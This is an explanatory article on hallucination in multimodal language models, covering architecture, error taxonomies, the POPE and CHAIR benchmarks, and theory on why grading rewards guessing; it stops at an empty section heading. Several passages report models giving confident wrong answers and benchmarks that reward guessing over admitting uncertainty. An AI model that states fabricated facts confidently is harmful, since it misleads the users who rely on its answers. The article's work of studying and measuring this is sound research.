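# Hallucination in multimodal models: what is inherited from the language model, and what images, sound and video add

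## How is a language model made to see, and what counts as a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Trained on a very large body of text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, writes one, and repeats. A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text. The most common kind is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Developers usually build one from existing parts. A vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers called features. A small network called an adapter (also projector or connector) converts the features into inputs that the language model, called the backbone, can process. The backbone then writes the answer. According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), most models still used a pretrained vision encoder in November 2026.

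These models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, or get facts wrong about things that are. A common explanation is that some of these errors are inherited from the language model and others come from the components added to it. To judge that explanation, we need to know roughly what each part does.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier in Argentina and asks, "In which country is this?" The processing is simplest to follow in LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built from an existing encoder and language model in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA is old and weak by present standards, but its design is still the usual one.

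The encoder first cuts the photograph into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. LLaVA used images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches 14 pixels on a side, which makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. The encoder then lets the patches exchange information through a process called self-attention. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes this as refining each patch so that it captures both local detail and the whole scene. For example, a list that first recorded some pale blue pixels can end up reflecting that they belong to a wall of ice.

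These features are not yet in a form the backbone can use. Inside a language model every word (strictly every token, a word or piece of a word) is a list of numbers of fixed length. LLaVA's adapter is a single matrix $W$ that converts the features to that length:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the features and $H_v$ the resulting sequence of visual tokens. The backbone processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, and never receives the pixels themselves.

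The backbone is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises the list of numbers at every position in the sequence. Within a layer, many units called attention heads move information from one position to another, which is how something recorded at a patch can reach the place where the next word is due. After the last layer the model produces a probability for each possible next token. For an answer of $L$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_L$, the probabilities multiply:

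$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after "The glacier is in" the model gives "Argentina" a probability of 0.6 and "Chile" 0.3. It may write either, depending on how the next word is selected, and both make a fluent sentence. The formula conditions each word on the image, the question and the words already written, but it has no step that compares the finished sentence with the image.

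Researchers often train linear probes to find out what information a layer holds. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict one fact from the model's internal features. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) trained one at every layer of five vision-language models to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. A successful probe shows that the layer holds the information, but not that the model uses it to answer. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as overwriting the features and checking whether the answer changes.

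### Two stages of training and three designs

Training usually has two stages. The first aligns the adapter. Liu and colleagues used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and adjusted only the matrix $W$ until the language model could produce the captions, keeping the weights of the encoder and the language model frozen. The second stage is instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions and follow requests about images. For this they used 158,000 examples and updated both $W$ and the language model, but kept the encoder frozen.

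A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those 158,000 examples from human captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, without access to the images. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suspected that such synthetic instructions contain details the language model made up, so that the student model learns from answers that describe things not in the picture.

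LLaVA is an adapter-based model. Some adapters are a matrix or a small network, like LLaVA's, while others use trained queries to extract selected information from the visual features. A second design, cross-attention, keeps the image out of the word sequence and lets the text positions look up the visual features instead. The classic example is *Flamingo* (2022), which does this through new layers inserted between those of a frozen language model. Each new layer has a gate that starts closed, so at the beginning of training the combined model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

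The third design is the native model, which Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, define as one trained from the ground up on all modalities, instead of joined from finished parts. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual training recipe, in which images and text alternate in one sequence, but the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is still calculated only on the text tokens.

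The label "natively multimodal" is used loosely. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, yet four of the five models have a separate vision encoder whose weights stayed frozen during pre-training. The 12B model, the only one without an encoder, passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels through one matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, while the larger models use an encoder with 550 million.

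A model without a separate encoder still has to encode the image, though, and its early layers seem to do this. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave Gemma 4 12B the same image with different captions and compared the internal features. The features hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, as one would expect if those layers were processing the image alone, like an encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that the early layers took on a similar role in models they trained themselves.

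Researchers have not settled how well a backbone can do the encoder's job. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal total compute, encoder-free models were worse at visual questions than models with encoders at every size they tried, even when they enlarged the backbone by as many parameters as the encoder would have had. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that encoder-free models catch up at roughly $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, and considerably later for captioning and for reading text in images. The gap remained in Brown and colleagues' largest runs, which exceeded that figure. But Brown and colleagues scored answers to test questions, while Chen and colleagues measured prediction loss, and the two groups used different types of backbone, so neither result refutes the other.

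### Unfaithful or false

In the broad sense, a model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that its input or the facts do not support. The input can easily support a statement that the facts do not, or the reverse, and the glacier photograph can provide an example of each.

Suppose the model writes "A tour boat is passing in front of the ice", but the photograph contains no boat. The statement is unfaithful to the input, and anyone can check it against the photograph without knowing anything about glaciers. Now suppose the model correctly names the Perito Moreno Glacier but adds that it lies in Chile. This is factually false, but nothing in the photograph contradicts it, so checking it requires an outside source such as an atlas. Venhoff and colleagues based their test of factual recall on this difference. They first asked each model to identify the subject of the picture and excluded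 every case where it failed, so that the remaining errors were not failures of recognition.

Some cases are harder to classify. If the model calls the glacier Grey Glacier, which really is in Chile, the name conflicts with the picture, but only somebody who could tell the two glaciers apart would notice. An answer can also be true but unfaithful to the input. In a text example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives Google's founding year as 2001, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. The visual equivalent is a counterfactual image, one altered to contradict common knowledge. If the image shows a dog with five legs and the model answers that it has four, the answer is true of dogs in general but wrong about the image.

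Papers define hallucination differently. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes factuality and faithfulness as the two types known from text, but notes that multimodal research deals mostly with disagreement between answer and image. *OmniHallu* (2026) defines hallucination as this kind of mismatch, whether the input is images, video or audio. An output is hallucinated if any claim in it contradicts the input or is unsupported by it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sides with researchers who would exclude factuality from the term entirely, because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination in their sense requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

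The related terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted in meaning. For image captions, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) called a hallucinated object intrinsic if it was wrong given the image, and extrinsic if the image could not show whether it existed. In *The Map of Misbelief*, "extrinsic" refers to a failure of the knowledge a model learned from its training data.

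The choice of definition affects which hallucinations can be traced to the language model. Under the narrow definition, putting the glacier in Chile is not a hallucination, so factual errors about geography inherited from the backbone do not count. The backbone could still pass on a tendency to write what usually goes with a scene. The broad definition counts errors from both sources. It also includes confident errors, which are false statements made with no sign of doubt where the model could have said it did not know.

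### POPE and CHAIR

Two tests dominate the measurements, and both concern invented objects.

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, is the older. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, let a model write a caption, extract the objects it names, and compare them with the objects known to be in the image. The test has two scores:

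$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. The bench is one of three objects the caption names, along with the person and the phone, so the first score is 0.33 and the second, for this single caption, is 1. The list of true objects combines human labels with human captions, because each source misses objects the other includes. It covers only 80 kinds of everyday object, and a list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to "person".

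The scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with two nearly equivalent prompts, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". From the first prompt to the second, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the average caption length rose from 64 words to 91. A longer caption gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so comparisons between models mean little unless the prompt and caption length are kept the same.

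That instability led Li and colleagues to design POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. The random setting uses any absent object, the popular setting uses those most frequent in the whole image collection, and the adversarial setting uses those that most often appear together with what is in the picture. For a photograph of a laid table without a fork, the adversarial setting would probably include a question about a fork. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested in 2023, got 88.7% right in the random setting, 81.4% in the popular and 74.4% in the adversarial.

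A POPE score is hard to interpret without the proportion of "yes" answers. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 66.7, which makes it look better than it is. In 2023 LLaVA came very close to this, answering "yes" 99.1% of the time in the adversarial setting, with an F1 score of 67.0.

Both tests remain in use in 2026. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR with a prompt that asks for a detailed description, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) runs POPE on 1,500 images. Either test could detect an invented boat in front of the glacier but not the wrong country, so a good result is little evidence that a model avoids false facts.

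### The argument from inheritance

Before the current models existed, researchers had already considered that a false caption can come from misreading the image or from predicting likely words. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the errors of captioning systems with the predictions of two separate models, one that had only the image and one that had only the preceding words. When a captioner added a fork to its description of a plate of food with broccoli, the words-only model had also predicted a fork, while the image-only model had predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the words-only model's predictions. These systems were small networks trained on captions, built before anyone attached an encoder to a large language model. In 2023, Li and colleagues noted that language models and earlier vision-language models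 both hallucinate, and asked whether models that combine the two would as well.

Spelled out, the argument has three premises.

1. Language models make confident errors, for reasons that lie in their training.
2. Multimodal training leaves most of the language model in place, and the language model still writes the answer.
3. The encoder and the adapter make errors of their own, which the backbone cannot reliably notice.

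A multimodal model makes both inherited and modality-specific errors, and the two interact. Inherited errors are those the language model backbone would also make, or is disposed to make, from text alone. Modality-specific errors arise only because the model has to take in an image, a sound or a video.

Bai and colleagues accept the first premise without argument, writing that hallucination "originates from LLMs themselves". But the premise describes a tendency that developers train against, and the more they reduce it, the less a multimodal model inherits. Google DeepMind, for example, included examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 4's later training to reduce hallucinations, and reports better factuality scores as a result.

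How well the second premise holds depends on the model's design. It clearly holds for Flamingo, whose language model never changed. LLaVA's second training stage changed the language model, though with a modest number of examples. Gemma 4 12B was trained from scratch without an encoder, so it had no earlier language model to inherit from. For a model like that, the premise has to be weakened to the claim that learning to predict text with images mixed in produces the same habits as learning to predict text alone.

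The third premise rests on the fact that the backbone receives only the converted features and cannot go back to the original photograph. If the encoder produces similar features for a distant boat and a floating block of ice, the later layers can only rely on what usually floats in front of a glacier. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of interaction, in which unclear or distorted images can strengthen the influence of the language prior, meaning the answer the model expects before it takes the image into account.

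## What kinds of false statement do multimodal models make?

Researchers published three surveys in 2024 that sort these errors into types and collect explanations for them. Most of the models they discuss date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, but later classifications still build on the surveys' categories.

### Three surveys from 2024

In their February 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues classified errors about images by task and by content. The task is either judgement or description. A model makes a judgement error if it answers "yes" when a user shows it a picture of three birds and asks whether there is a cat. It makes a description error if it gets something wrong while describing the image in its own words. The content of an error can be an object, an attribute or a relation. One description in the survey contains all three kinds. The model mentions a laptop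 and a small dog that are not there, wrongly gives a man long hair, and wrongly places a bicycle in front of him.

Bai and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) use the same division by content but put the types in order. They count a mistake as an attribute error only if the model has the object right, and as a relation error only if it has both the objects and their attributes right. They pay little attention to omissions, partly because human judges mind a wrong detail more than a missing one. *A Survey of Hallucination in Large Visual Language Models* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions much the same errors and adds false statements about what things are doing.

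The three groups agree less about causes. All blame the training data, but for different reasons. Liu and colleagues point to yes/no questions whose answer is mostly "yes", which teach a model to agree with whatever the question suggests. Bai and colleagues add that models learn which objects usually appear together, so they tend to report a microwave too in a kitchen with a refrigerator. Lan and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, suspect training data written by other models, and note that some misleading examples survive manual cleaning.

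Bai and colleagues also describe an unresolved dispute over how detailed training captions should be. One group of researchers argued that captions usually leave out positions, attributes and minor objects, so the model never learns to connect these details with the image. Another group suspected that captions contain more detail than the model can detect, and that this trains it to describe things it cannot see.

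Liu and colleagues list two causes of hallucination in the vision encoder, low image resolution and training that favours the main objects over backgrounds, numbers and relations. Bai and colleagues say more generally that even the best encoder may lose information. Lan and colleagues do not list the encoder as a separate cause, but they note that a model relies on the language model's knowledge when the encoder supplies too little information.

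All three surveys discuss the adapter as a possible source of hallucination. Liu and colleagues suspect that a single linear layer is too simple to connect images with language, and that adapters with a fixed number of trained queries, such as 32, cannot carry everything in an image. Bai and colleagues agree about the queries and add that features from a linear adapter remain visibly different from the language model's representations of words. Lan and colleagues describe a "modality gap" and illustrate it with a red and white sign that a model called a "red and white Chinese character". This example doesn't show that the adapter was at fault, because the encoder might just as well have failed to tell a sign from a character.

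Bai and colleagues observe that the language model backbone is usually much larger and stronger than the encoder, so what it learned from text can override what the image shows. For example, a model may call a red banana yellow. Lan and colleagues mention the same conflict and note that the backbone's knowledge can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues add that instruction tuning can require answers that go beyond what the backbone learned in its original training.

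Researchers differ on how to classify decoding, the word-by-word production of the answer. Liu and colleagues and Lan and colleagues treat the random choice between likely words as part of the language model's contribution. Liu and colleagues also include the tendency to attend to the text already written at the expense of the image, but Bai and colleagues list this tendency under inference, separately from the parts of the model. A count of how often researchers blame the language model would therefore depend on whose categories one used.

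Bai and colleagues write that in a model joined from finished parts, the error of each module "can be accumulated". This is close to the third premise of the argument from inheritance, but they infer it from the design and do not measure it.

### Later classifications

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, took the split between faithfulness and factuality from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and applied it to images. They divide faithfulness errors into object, attribute and scene levels. The scene level includes relations and adds events and mistakes about the setting as a whole, which the older types did not cover. They divide factuality errors into those that contradict common knowledge and those that contradict specialist knowledge.

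Their examples of factuality errors do not fit the idea of an inherited error well, because the errors need not come from false information in the language model. In one example, the model mistakes the Louvre in Paris for the Egyptian pyramids. In another, it describes an X-ray of lungs affected by COVID-19 as healthy. A language model may contain the correct facts about where the Louvre is and what COVID-19 does to the lungs, and the combined model can still fail to recognise either in a picture. Venhoff and colleagues, who wanted to test factual recall, would have excluded the Louvre answer as a failure of recognition.

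In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw their types of hallucination from cognitive science and compare language models' errors with errors in human language processing. For models that also take images, they stress that interactions between modalities add complexity. The comparison with people may suggest hypotheses, but similar mistakes in a person and a model are weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

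In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a broader survey of research up to May 2025, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence, which is close to confident error. They also point to a cause in training that classifying errors by object, attribute and relation does not capture. Instruction data usually contain an answer to every question, so a model trained on them learns to answer even when it cannot do so correctly. Yang and colleagues recommend teaching models to refuse, and list extending refusal beyond text as future work.

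The most detailed scheme here is the one Jin, Huang and colleagues used in *HalluScope* (July 2026). They trained two models to find the false passages in an answer about an image and give each passage one of 12 labels. The labels come from MHALO, a 2025 benchmark, and cover six errors of perception and six of reasoning. Reasoning errors need their own labels because, as *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* noted in 2023, vision-language models can reason wrongly after recognising every visual element correctly.

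### The types in one table

The table below combines these schemes. Suppose the photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier also shows three red kayaks in the middle of the water, pointing away from the ice. A rectangular viewing platform is at the left edge, with five people on it and a sign reading "Boats 10:30".

The last column shows whether a text-only model could make the same error when given a correct written description of the photograph. "Yes" means that it could make the error without contradicting the description. "No" means that the error is a misreading of the picture, so a text-only model could write the same sentence only by contradicting its input. "Partly" means that it could add something the description doesn't mention.

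| Type | Example of a false answer | Could it occur in a text-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "A tour boat is passing the ice." | Partly |
| Visible text | "The sign reads 'Boats 18:30'." | No |
| Number of things of one kind | "There are four kayaks." | No |
| Colour | "The kayaks are yellow." | No |
| Shape | "The viewing platform is round." | No |
| Position or direction of one thing | "The kayaks point towards the ice." | No |
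| Event or action | "The kayakers are racing each other." | Partly |
| Landmark | "This is Grey Glacier." | No |
| Specialist image | "These lungs are healthy", about an X-ray of diseased lungs | No |
| Comparison of numbers | "There are more kayaks than people on the platform." | Yes |
| Spatial relation | "The platform is to the right of the kayaks." | Yes |
| Logic | "People are standing nearby, so the ice cannot break off." | Yes |
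| Calculation | "Three kayaks with two seats each have room for eight." | Yes |
| Knowledge | "The Perito Moreno Glacier is in Chile." | Yes |
| Misunderstood question | "The ice is blue", in answer to "Which country is this?" | Yes |

Sound and video allow further errors, such as reporting events in the wrong order.

All six of HalluScope's reasoning types, the last six rows, could occur without an image. But Jin and colleagues separate reasoning errors from perception errors largely by how a checker would confirm them, and a perception error is one that somebody can verify directly by looking at the image. The two categories therefore don't establish whether an error was inherited from the language model or added by the use of images. The invented tour boat counts as a perception error even if the encoder represented the image correctly and the backbone added a boat because tourists often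 visit glaciers by boat. Similarly, putting the platform on the wrong side is classed as a reasoning error, even if it happened because the encoder failed to preserve the platform's position.

### Four kayaks

The schemes classify the false answer "There are four kayaks" differently. Bai and colleagues would call it an attribute error, because the kayaks exist and the model got only one of their properties wrong. They acknowledge that other researchers treat counting as a separate type, and their table of benchmarks lists it under "others" for three tests. Chen and colleagues would call it an object-level error, because they regard the number of things, like their kind and location, as basic information about what is in the image.

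HalluScope labels an error according to how the model reaches its answer. Suppose an image shows three kayaks. If the model simply writes "four kayaks", that is a perception error, a wrong number for one kind of object. If it writes "two kayaks on the left and one on the right, so four in all", it has perceived the kayaks correctly but added wrongly, so the same answer counts as a calculation error, which is a type of reasoning error.

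If a model wrongly answers "four kayaks" without showing its reasoning, at least three faults could be responsible. The encoder may have represented one long kayak as two. The backbone may be biased toward even numbers of kayaks, or it may have added incorrectly. Only the encoder error requires an image, but the label "attribute" or "object" fits all three equally well.

This is a practical problem for people who label such errors. Jin and colleagues had three annotators check the labels of 100 examples, including where each false passage began and ended. Any two annotators agreed in 66% to 76% of cases. They usually agreed that a passage was false but sometimes disagreed about its type, for example whether it was a wrong number or a wrong calculation.

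Models have similar trouble. Jin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 in 2026 on captions with known errors. It found 85.4% of the object errors and labelled nearly all of those correctly. It found 64.2% of the relation errors but mislabelled about half of those, so it both found and correctly labelled only 31.5% of all relation errors.

### How much do the types explain?

The mix of errors in HalluScope's training data is weak evidence of how often current models make each type, because Jin and colleagues built the collection to train a detector. Object errors make up 25.5% of the labelled passages, and misunderstood questions only 0.34%. In 46.5% of the 27,666 training examples, however, another model, Gemini 3 Pro, inserted errors into correct answers, under instructions to use several types. A further 10,742 examples came from two earlier datasets of flawed answers. In the remaining 4,047,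 about 15%, the model under study, Qwen3-VL-8B, had itself answered a question wrongly.

The surveys have a similar bias towards objects. In Bai and colleagues' table of 30 benchmarks, 23 test for invented or misidentified objects, 12 for wrong attributes and 10 for wrong relations. Object errors are prominent in the literature at least partly because researchers have more tests for them. The surveys also disagree about what some benchmarks cover. Liu and colleagues list M-HalDetect and MMHal-Bench as covering objects, attributes and relations, but Bai and colleagues don't list either as covering attributes or relations.

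The evidence about causes is weaker still. Surveys collect explanations that other researchers have proposed, but they seldom measure how much each cause contributes. The backbone might account for most errors in one model and few in another, and the same list of causes would fit both. Measuring each cause's share requires experiments that change one part of a model and keep the others fixed.

Agreement between the surveys adds little evidence, because they draw on many of the same studies and the same few models, chiefly LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Some of the causes they propose apply only to models of that period. For instance, Bai and colleagues suggest that vision-language models hallucinate because their developers skip training on human feedback, but Liu and colleagues had already described LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on it.

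The types have some practical value. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B feedback on its own answers to 733 questions, over four rounds. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 76.8% when they told the model only that its answer was wrong, to 77.6% when they marked the false passages, and to 79.4% when they also named the type of each error and gave matching instructions. Explaining what was wrong and why raised it to 81.2%. Adding the types and instructions to the marked passages gained only about 13 more correct answers, and most of the improvement came from telling the model its answer was wrong.

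### What hallucination researchers would prefer

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey that asked 24 researchers, each the first author of a paper on hallucination in text, which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations. Respondents could choose as many as they liked. Nineteen (79.2%) chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether the model lacks a fact or has it and misapplies it. Eighteen (75.0%) chose the origin of the error, meaning whether it arose in training or in the production of the answer. The type of error was in a middle group of dimensions, each chosen by between 41% and 50% of respondents. Task type, input modality and multimodality came last, with between 8.3% and 16.7%.

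These researchers would rather classify errors by why they happen than by where, while most image taxonomies do the reverse. The sample is small, though, and all of its members had published on text, so their lack of interest in modality is unsurprising and does not show that the kind of input makes no difference. Kim and colleagues also advocate a classification based on the two most popular dimensions, but they collected the answers before telling the respondents about it.

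Twenty-three of the same 24 authors said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues also examined 91 papers on text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error as hallucination, whether or not the model's answer was hedged.

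In their own classification, Kim and colleagues take a wrong answer and ask the question again with different wording, instructions and settings for choosing words. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from research on people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every version produces a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, they call the error a "confabulation". If no version produces the correct answer but at least one expresses uncertainty, they do not count the case as a hallucination.

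In tests on factual questions with two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. These labels depend on how many rewordings of each question are tried. Another rewording can show that the model had the knowledge after all, but it can't cancel an earlier correct answer. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors where the model can't access the knowledge. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels.

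Kim and colleagues did not test images, but the method could help explain the miscounted kayaks. If a model that answered "four" reliably answers "three" when the user rewords the question, the information needed to count them must have passed through the encoder and the adapter, so the fault lies in how the backbone used it. If every wording produces "four", the information may have been lost before it reached the backbone, or the backbone's expectation may have overridden it.

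## Which confident errors does the language model bring with it?

The argument that multimodal models inherit hallucinations starts with errors that language models make from text alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that in May 2025 they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The test involved no image, so a multimodal model built on this kind of language model could make the same kind of error without any fault in its encoder or adapter.

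The group, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version of their explanation in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). They argue that pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, produces a model that makes errors, and that the way developers grade models afterwards discourages the model from admitting doubt.

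### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a response with an easier task, classifying a given response as valid or not. Any language model can be used for the easier task by counting a response as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that classifies responses poorly in this way must also generate errors when it writes.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible responses into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Half of its test cases are valid responses drawn from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of cases it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model itself writes an error,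 then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total probability of those responses in the training data. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by scaling its probabilities for those responses up or down.

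The factor of 2 is easiest to see for errors that the judge wrongly accepts. Half of the test consists of errors, all equally common, so each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. The judge accepts only responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes each of these errors at least twice as often as it occurs in the test. The model gives too little probability to valid responses that the judge wrongly rejects, and if the model is calibrated, the missing probability goes to errors.

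Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.5. With $\delta$ at zero, the model must be wrong at least 99.7% of the time, which is almost exactly its real error rate of 364 in 365.

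A calibrated model can still make confident errors. This model reasonably gives every date a low probability, but when it writes an answer it has to pick one, and "15 June" reads the same whether its probability was 0.3% or 99%.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from other examples, but birthdays do not. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how often the training data repeat them. Let $sr$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

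$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term shrinks slowly, lowering this bound by about 12 percentage points with a million examples and half a point with a billion.

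The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, but they help estimate how many facts it never saw. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much a sample has missed from the number of things that appear in it only once. If there are many of these, there are probably many more that do not appear at all, and the model gets those unseen facts wrong. Capital cities appear so often that $sr$, the share of facts seen only once, is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

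Other errors arise because a model represents its input badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. The model receives chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A backbone that miscounts the kayaks in an image may have a similar problem, since it receives features instead of pixels.

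The general bound also covers models that take images, because it requires only prompts and responses, and a prompt can include a photograph. A native multimodal model is therefore not exempt just because it had no earlier language model to inherit from. The bound for one-off facts is harder to apply to images. Its proof assumes answers that follow from no pattern, but the number of kayaks in a photograph follows from what is visible, even though almost every photograph is unique. The name of a stranger in a holiday photo would fit the assumption better.

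Both bounds apply to models straight after pretraining. OpenAI stresses in its summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. Later training could teach it to do so.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do this because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.6$ on average, and the model should decline. In general, if a wrong answer loses $L$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$.

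| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score, 10% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

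The penalty for wrong answers affects which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. Accuracy favors o4-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores much higher if a wrong answer loses one point, averaging −0.05 against −0.56. When the instructions stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

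Stating the penalty for wrong answers helps only to a limited extent. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors in all four, but it also lowered their scores under ordinary grading (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method.

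All this shows that guessing can raise a model's score, but not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from grading. Benchmarks mostly affect models indirectly, when developers use the scores to choose training data and decide which version to release. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the idea that grading encourages overconfidence, but reinforcement learning also changed much else about the model.

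### Do image benchmarks reward guessing too?

Kalai and colleagues did not review image tests, but POPE has the same problem. It accepts only "yes" or "no", so a model that cannot tell whether there is a fork on the table has an even chance of a point if it guesses and none if it answers that it is unsure. Multiple-choice image tests also reward guessing. CHAIR does not, because it counts only the objects that a caption names, so a caption that names only the obvious objects gets a perfect score.

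A few researchers have built image tests that give credit for admitting ignorance. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) includes a set of questions for which the only correct response is to express uncertainty. An answer counts as correct if it contains a phrase from a list, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 100%. Researchers therefore have to combine such a test with ordinary questions.

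In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models the same image questions repeatedly to find out which ones they could answer. The models tended to give an answer even to questions they couldn't answer correctly, and did better when the prompt encouraged them to express uncertainty. We would expect this behaviour from a backbone that had learned to guess, though instruction data in which every image question has an answer could also produce it.

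### Attention heads that survive multimodal training

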